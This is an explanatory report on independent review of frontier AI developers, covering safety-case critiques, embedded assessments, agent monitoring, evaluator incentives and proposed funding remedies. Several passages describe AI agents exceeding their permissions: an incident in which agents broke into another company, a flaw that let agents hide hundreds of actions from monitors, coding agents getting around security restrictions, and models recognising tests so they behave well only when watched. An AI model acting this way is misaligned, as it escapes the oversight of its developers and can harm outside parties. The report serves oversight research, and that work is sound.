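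Several of the gaps the reviewers found concern the safety case's scope. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that would make it more powerful. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A safety case adequate for a small laboratory might be far too weak for the whole company.

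It was also unclear when the case would stop being valid. The model is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain abilities, but Google DeepMind is working to improve some of them because a model that understands its situation is more useful to customers. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer applied.

The reviewers' most damaging criticism was of the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing such harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy in place of the promised "threat modelling and examples". As counterexamples, they cited two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows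 computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software change caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

The changes at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike both got past the normal controls without exceptional stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it supports their point less well than they suggest, but CrowdStrike's was comfortably above it. Both changes were mistakes, and a company may be better at spotting sabotage than errors. Even so, a model with permission to change an important system might need to get only one harmful update accepted.

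This shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor stealth, even if the tests measured it correctly, was weaker evidence of safety than Google DeepMind had claimed. It does not show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers could not say how much this mattered to the release, because they could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to make its decision or had written it only as research. When they published in April 2026, Google had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

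The team recommends that reviewers obtain a definition of the harm, a description of the system and where people will use it, the decision the case supports, and how long it remains valid. Reviewers should also do their own analysis of how the system could cause harm before comparing it with the developer's. The team tried to calculate how strongly each test result supported the argument, but found the exercise useful mainly because it made them think about the evidence from different angles.

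In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar verdict with access to non-public material that Anthropic shared. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. As with Google DeepMind's case, the risk could still be low even though the claim was poorly supported.

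Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests. A developer that publishes this much gives critics more to fault than one that releases a model with a few reassuring sentences. Counting the gaps reviewers find would therefore be a poor way to compare companies, and it might encourage developers to explain less.

### METR's assessment of four companies

A model can pass every test before public release and still cause problems inside the company that built it. To study that risk, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used their own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May.

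METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* focuses on "rogue deployments", groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. Each also supplied private information on what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR combined this with published research and its own tests, wrote a private report for each company, and then wrote the public one.

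METR asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to do so under the company's safeguards. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months.

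The word "plausibly" is imprecise, and METR did not estimate the probability of a rogue deployment or claim to have found one. The conclusion is still useful in practice, because a company that accepted it would watch its internal agents closely even if its latest model had passed every test for public release.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident fits METR's warning that internal agents could exceed their permissions, although attacking another company is different from a lasting rogue deployment. OpenAI was one of the four companies in METR's assessment, but it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

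Reviewing a whole company can catch problems that separate model tests miss, such as a good monitoring system that covers too few agents. In this case, it also meant less detail about each company. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, and any of them could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell which had the weakest protection. The assessment did not approve or reject any release, and METR designed it to run periodically rather than follow the launch calendar.

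### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessment lets a reviewer examine systems that a company would otherwise only describe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, which METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

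That is an impressive result for one person in three weeks, and it suggests that Anthropic's own staff had missed things they could have found. The work covered only some of the monitoring systems, so it could establish weaknesses in those but provided little evidence about the rest.

METR then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. Their staff investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

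METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to the news outlet CNA, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises.

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also identified a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

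Much as with GPT-5.5, outsiders found a weakness, OpenAI reported a repair, and the outsiders could not confirm the repair. The monitoring system was also changing while the researchers studied it. They assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings may not describe the version OpenAI was using when they published their summary in October.

Later arrangements provide much more staff time. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will contribute 24 person-months, compared with less than one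 in METR's pilot at Anthropic.

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could work against the company's intentions without its safeguards detecting it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
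- Staff could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The first and third of these would be almost impossible to check from outside, since they depend on training data and on records of what models did at work. thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but has not kept its chief executive's promise to give them employee-like access. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it thinks the assessment needs. An employee who notices something odd can usually look at a neighbouring system, but an evaluator with a list of permitted resources may have to ask the company first.

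Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with full access will see trade secrets, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about such evaluators taking information to rivals. Helping evaluators also takes staff away from other work. But nuclear plants, banks and food factories already admit inspectors. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated parts of the business, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They argue that having evaluators work inside the company can protect secrets better than remote testing, because sensitive material stays in the building.

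### Assurance levels

These reviews differ widely, and a company could call any of them an "independent evaluation" without telling customers how much it involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The level describes how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. It doesn't measure safety, so a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company was doing badly.

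| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | Confidence it supports | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Access to a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about that system | Yes, it matches the best practice of early 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More private information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
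| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions, and a wider view of systems, procedures and risks | Greater confidence across the company | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something important | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet |

Suppose a company claims to monitor all its internal agents. An auditor at the lowest level might test the monitor on examples from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare the company's list of agents with records of its computer use. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that no significant group of agents was missing from both the list and the records. Nobody yet knows how to do that for a company with several huge data centres.

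Evidence for the higher levels could include the inner workings of models, training details, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. The embedded pilots obtained some of this, but only for a narrow part of each company. METR's assessment of the four companies had the breadth of AAL-2, but it depended heavily on what each company chose to supply. Neither the pilots nor the assessment could rule out deliberate deception.

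Many of the proposal's co-authors come from organisations that evaluate AI and would gain work if companies adopted it. The proposal does not claim that existing methods can deliver AAL-3 or AAL-4, which counts somewhat in its favour. Even if nobody ever reached those two top levels, the scale would be useful to a sceptical reader because it would make it harder for a company to present a few days of testing as a full audit.

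### Short tests and models that notice them

Testers often get only a few days to evaluate a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's review of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The evaluator Palisade Research reports that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

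The lost days matter most when a tester finds nothing. Suppose a safeguard has a flaw that takes an expert 100 hours to find on average, and that the expert is equally likely to find it in each hour of work. The chance that a test lasting *H* hours misses the flaw is

*e*^(−*H*/100)

In an invented example, two experts who work eight hours a day put in 64 hours over four days and miss the flaw about 53% of the time. Over 20 days, they put in 320 hours and miss it about 4% of the time. Attackers have no deadline, so after release they may soon find a flaw that a short test missed. AISI's six hours of testing were enough for GPT-5.5 because they produced a failure, but six hours without one would have been little evidence that no flaw existed.

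External testers also lack information. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers of public reports often cannot learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company understated a bad result. Even an evaluator who works with the company may not know what its staff recently found, and may then spend limited time repeating the staff's tests instead of looking for something new.

Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model might behave well in the test and differently in deployment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models "in contexts where they believe they are not being watched or controlled".

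Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their scenarios. If they run 1,000 scenarios, they should expect to see it once and have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the model could not recognise tests, they would expect ten cases and almost certainly see at least one. Running more scenarios would help, but not if the model recognised every test.

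Embedded reviewers can partly avoid the problem of models recognizing tests by studying what models have already done in real work. Apollo's plan to look for attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use relies on records of that work. METR also had access to models' raw reasoning, which may reveal that a model suspects a test. Neither method is certain to work, since company records may be incomplete and a model could learn to hide its reasoning, but both are better than relying on staged scenarios alone.

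Measurement is also immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on much of its subject, partly because the technology changes quickly. A frontier model's capabilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it, so testers who leave out an important combination may get a precise result that doesn't reflect what the model can do.

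Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that extending an evaluation from one model to a whole system, and then to many agents working together, adds more sources of variation to the result. The widest reviews therefore give the least exact measurements, even though they cover the places where harm is likely to arise. A narrow test is easier to repeat but may miss that harm altogether.

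Outside testing still has value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI, considers test results among the best available evidence about models' safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some distant goal. When tests are uncertain, the failures they find deserve more weight than the absence of failures, though a developer in a hurry will be tempted to do the opposite.

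### Findings that bind nobody

A developer can receive a reviewer's findings and release the model unchanged. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio's evaluators complain that companies often decide the scope of testing and don't have to act on the results. Some laws have begun to require audits, but the reviews described here were mostly voluntary and gave the reviewer no power over a launch.

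Voluntary reviews can still change what developers do. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, and reported fixes after METR and Redwood examined its monitoring. Most of the public evidence of success involves specific flaws that were easy to fix, which companies have good reason to repair because they could be embarrassing later. It is much harder for a company to act on a finding that its argument is weak or that it should slow down.

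Charnock and colleagues want embedded reviewers to have continuous access. These reviewers could repeat an attack after the company claims to have fixed the problem, which is the step missing from both OpenAI cases. Continuous access also helps with short deadlines, because reviewers who already know the systems and have signed the agreements do not have to start again for each launch. It also helps keep findings current, since they sometimes go out of date within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues.

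They also recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. That may be too slow to affect a particular release, since a typical lead lasts only about seven weeks. Reviewers would need to warn the company as soon as they found something serious, then describe what happened next in the quarterly report.

Under this proposal, the company would also have to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, how it would adopt them, and what progress it had made. A senior employee responsible for safety would be accountable for reviewing the findings. The company could still refuse a recommendation, but if it gave its reasons, customers, investors and other experts could judge the decision. At present, they often don't know that anyone made a recommendation.

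Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to be able to bypass the staff they work with and report the most serious problems to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if the company's own bodies fail to act. At OpenAI, this could give reviewers real influence over a release without giving them a veto, because the board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, but only if someone tells it about the problem in time.

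## Who chooses, pays and can restrict the reviewer

An external reviewer has no direct stake in a model's release, but it may depend on a developer that does. If the reviewer could lose its fee, its next contract or its access over a critical report, it shares part of the developer's conflict of interest.

The choice of reviewer can bias a review even when every available reviewer is honest. A developer may prefer an evaluator whose methods tend to find fewer problems, or whose expertise is not in the area where the model is weak. The reviewer's own judgement can also be influenced. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists regular contracts from a single company, shares or bonuses tied to its performance, and the prospect of a job there later. Shares are a likely problem because some skilled assessors used to work for AI companies and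 often cannot sell their stock straight away.

The prospect of repeat work can matter more to an evaluator than the fee for any one review, even if the developer never threatens to withhold it. Suppose an evaluator makes $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and normally has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. If the developer renews next year, the evaluator can expect an average of ten more years of work, worth $2 million. A critical report that cut the chance of that renewal to 60% would cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, or 30% of $2 million.

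### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these arrangements change what reviewers report comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to be audited every year by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning 473 plants to the old system or the new one. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

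The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' numbers fell just under the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

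Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. The difference therefore came largely from the incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest, so comparing the two years gives weak evidence of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat checks were real. The effects of the parts may well depend on one another. In the earlier example, an evaluator saves $600,000 by writing a falsely favourable report. If a repeat check covers one report in five and always exposes a false one, the penalty would have to be at least $3 million to cancel that gain. Random assignment removes most of the gain, so a much smaller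 bonus or penalty could then be enough.

Several features of the Gujarat audits have no close match in AI. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare its reading with the first. There is no equivalent measurement of whether a model would deceive its developer, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while AI has a few frontier developers and a handful of evaluators able to examine them.

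The honesty of Gujarat's auditors is more likely to carry over to AI testing than the plants' response to their reports. The auditors reported to a regulator that could punish or even close a plant, so a truthful report gave the plant a reason to cut its pollution. An AI developer that receives a truthful report can usually still release the model.

AI evaluators may also be less biased to begin with. Many are non-profits that need a reputation for candour, and some have published findings that a developer would not have welcomed. METR (2026), a critical review of an Anthropic risk report published in May, found that a staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator. This is only one case, and an evaluator that lost work after a critical report might not say so publicly.

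### Bond ratings when the borrower pays

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, provide a second test in a market where reviewers care a great deal about their reputations. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

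When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out that borrowers became safer. But S&P chose when to switch, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. It also cannot establish which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. It does suggest that a reputation for independence did not fully protect a reviewer from the influence of whoever paid it.

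### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

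Ten days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi quotes many of the terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail about Apollo Research's access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) covers the limits on the other three organisations. Both developers chose their own reviewers. Some of the terms remain unclear.

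| Reviewer | Who pays | Access | Publication and redaction | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Unclear | Narrow investigations, such as one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unclear | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; reviewer may publicly dispute redactions | Unclear |
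| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR planned to use its own funds | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Same as the second tier | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Anthropic, Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Still under negotiation in October | Still under negotiation in October | Unclear |
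| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Unclear | Code, data, training records and model checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo writes the conclusions; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
| OpenAI, METR | Unclear | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Unclear | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves in advance | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
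| OpenAI, Goodfire | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings | Unclear |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what the two companies promised. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, and METR can tell the public when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR's access is comparable, but a government agency employs the bank inspectors and decides where to send them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and made the arrangement voluntarily.

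The first tier gives Anthropic far more influence. SecureBio needs permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please the company. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A right to comment would be enough for a developer to correct new reviewers' mistakes.

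Critics quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree with thezvi that the November agreements fall short of the employee-like access OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time.

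Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the review team. It also reports that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less extensive than one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the limits the magazine describes largely match those that Apollo itself disclosed.

METR may set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI picked. That run is the company's largest of its kind to date, so it would be hard to call the choice trivial. METR could still miss a problem that arose in another run.

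Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role from the other three. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that its client might want to buy has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that client. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer without being much of an independent check.

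### Influence without a fee

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, according to CNBC (2026), but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer controls the terms of an evaluation whether it commissions the evaluation or only agrees to it.

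The Hugging Face investigation supports them. METR and Redwood Research said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern shaped their judgement calls in writing, editing and redacting the report. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but no funding reform would have removed it, because it came from the need for future access.

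OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The gaps may not have been deliberate, but a reviewer with less time or persistence might have relied on the incomplete records.

Publication terms have varied a lot within one year. After its pilot at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report, but only some METR staff could see even a redacted copy. METR published more detailed findings in May. After the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions OpenAI made to their public summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can say whether it made major redactions,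 but they could not do so for this review.

Reviewers can tell readers how much a redaction matters without revealing what was redacted. In its assessment of four companies, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. If the next report omits that statement, readers have reason to ask whether its redactions matter to the conclusions.

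### The OpenAI dismissals and staff interviews

Employees often know about problems that no document records, so reviewers need to be able to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and a spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety if staff would not talk to outsiders.

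OpenAI disputed that account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with independent safety organisations.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information that the evaluator needed. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI punished similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. The two sides' public statements cannot settle either question. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could still discourage staff from talking to evaluators.

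The agreement with Apollo a month later made OpenAI an intermediary in these conversations. WXPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

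Some check of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But Apollo can't request confirmation without telling OpenAI what it heard. In a small team, that may identify who said it. An employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs might keep quiet.

METR proposed a safer arrangement in October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's terms could come closer to this if someone outside the company's management checked the claim against the relevant records without revealing which employee had prompted the search.

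### Trade secrets and security

The developers' worry about leaks to rivals is a serious reason to restrict what reviewers publish. A developer that could not protect its secrets might stop inviting reviewers, and the public would learn even less. The people who spoke to Reuters said the companies had considered assigning employees to observe embedded reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two developers at once.

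Some details would also be dangerous to publish. A full description of the flaws that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring could have helped an attacker, or an agent that found it online, if OpenAI had not yet fixed them. This is no longer a reason to withhold details once the company has fixed the flaws and the reviewer has confirmed the fix. A security redaction could therefore have an end date, extended only if the developer shows that the danger remains.

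Trade secrets are more difficult because a method can stay valuable for years and may also be evidence about risk. Anthropic, for example, withholds details of its model architecture from METR. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, that would matter a great deal to anyone assessing whether monitors could catch it scheming. One person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence about risk leads to arguments and redactions.

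OpenAI has agreed not to remove Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. The promise helps, but it is hard to enforce when a sentence is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers have a narrow right to redact, and that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. A developer that refuses a request for information would also have to give the evaluator its reasons.

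That still lets the developer decide what counts as a secret. A referee bound by the same confidentiality agreement could read only the disputed passages and decide whether they should stay. The developer would then expose little more than it had already shown the reviewer.

### Proposed remedies

Each of the main proposals addresses a different part of the problem. The table covers them separately, although several would work better together.

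| Remedy | Selection | Fees | Hope of repeat work | Shares and future jobs | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum conditions set by evaluators | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open | Closed if developers keep to the conditions |
| Philanthropic funding | Open | Closed | Partly closed | Open | Open |
| Levy paid into a common fund | Open | Closed | Partly closed | Open | Open |
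| Assignment by a third party | Closed | Partly closed | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Cooling-off period | Open | Open | Open | Closes jobs for a time, but not shares | Open |

Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. Reuters describes a public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, that calls for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. OpenAI accepts some of these proposals, saying that assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts, while developers should protect sensitive information.

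An evaluator can enforce such conditions only by refusing to work without them. If the few organisations with the right skills all refused, a developer would have to accept the conditions, go without a credible review, or hire a newcomer that accepted weaker terms. Retaliation is also hard to prove, because a developer that doesn't invite a critic back can usually give another reason.

Philanthropic funding lets an evaluator turn down the developer's money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Koivula and Tlaie wrote in 2025 that such funding was unpredictable and insufficient. METR's fundraising weakens the claim that it is insufficient, at least for one well-known organisation, but not the claim that it is unpredictable.

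Donors have their own interests. Some may hold shares in AI companies, while others may fear AI and be more willing to fund alarming findings. A donor-funded evaluator also depends on the developer. OpenAI is supplying the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests, and donors may lose interest in an evaluator if no developer will give it access.

A levy would provide steadier money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. But a levy on capital spending could miss a developer that rents its chips. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and the same rate applied to that sum would raise about $209 million over the life of the contracts.

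The fund could also be open to pressure. If two companies supplied most of the money, the fund would be reluctant to lose either one, and under a voluntary scheme a developer could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding.

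Paying through a fund accomplishes little if the developer still chooses the reviewer. In the earlier example, the evaluator stands to lose the same $600,000 whether the developer or a fund paid. Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose that the fund select assessors as well as pay them. This is closer to the Gujarat system and removes most of the reward for leniency.

The fund could draw lots for each job among the evaluators qualified to do it. Drawing from all evaluators would be crude because their skills differ so much. SecureBio specializes in biology, for example, so it would make little sense to send its staff to examine a system for monitoring agents. With five qualified evaluators, a developer would have a one in five chance of getting the most lenient, but only a one in 625 chance of getting it four times in a row. A developer could still object to a reviewer on security grounds, provided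 someone else judged the objection.

Someone has to decide which reviewers are qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June to help define independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models. Governments could also set such requirements through licensing. Strict requirements would keep out weak reviewers, but they could also leave so few that choosing among them by lot would make little difference.

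Koivula and Tlaie also want to replace a company's assessor after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation gives the assessor less hope of repeat work and brings in someone who may notice what the last reviewer missed. But it loses much of the knowledge that makes continuous embedded assessment useful. Replacing part of a team each year would lose less of it than replacing everyone at once.

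Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a developer's competitor, which would protect the developer's secrets. To protect the review itself, evaluators would have to wait before joining the company they assessed, because a reviewer who hopes to work there has a reason to be agreeable. A long wait could drive away good people in a field where AI companies are the main employers, so evaluators might need to be paid for it. Reviewers who already own shares in a developer would have to sell them or stay off that developer's reviews.

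Unlike the repeat checks and bonuses in Gujarat, none of these remedies directly rewards accuracy. A fund could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of reviews without seeing the first team's results. It could also hide a flaw in a test model or monitoring system and see which evaluators found it. Teams would lose credit for missing the flaw or for reporting flaws that did not exist, so the test would discourage both leniency and exaggeration. Finding a planted flaw is easier to score than predicting how a model will behave in use, and the results would give the fund some evidence about which reviewers to trust.

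## Shared tests, tools and reporting rules

A reviewer with secure funding and the right to publish still needs test questions, software, computing power and access to the model. If the developer supplies them, it regains some of the influence that independent funding took away. Developers, evaluators and governments can share these resources instead, and sharing each one limits a different choice.

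| Shared item | Developer's choice it removes | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | What the model must answer | Model version and elicitation |
| Software for running tests | How to run, score and record a test | Which tests to run |
| Secure access on standing terms | Whether to admit a reviewer for each release | Anything the terms leave open |
| Computing power | How long and hard a reviewer can test | Model version |
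| Human comparison data | What counts as novice or expert performance | What to conclude from the comparison |
| Reporting format | Which details to leave out | Whether to publish, unless a rule requires it |
| Acceptance threshold | What result is good enough | Which test to apply it to, unless that is shared too |

Developers that share test questions can still run the tests in different ways. When the UK AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59%. Two developers could therefore get very different results on identical questions because one let its model process fewer tokens.

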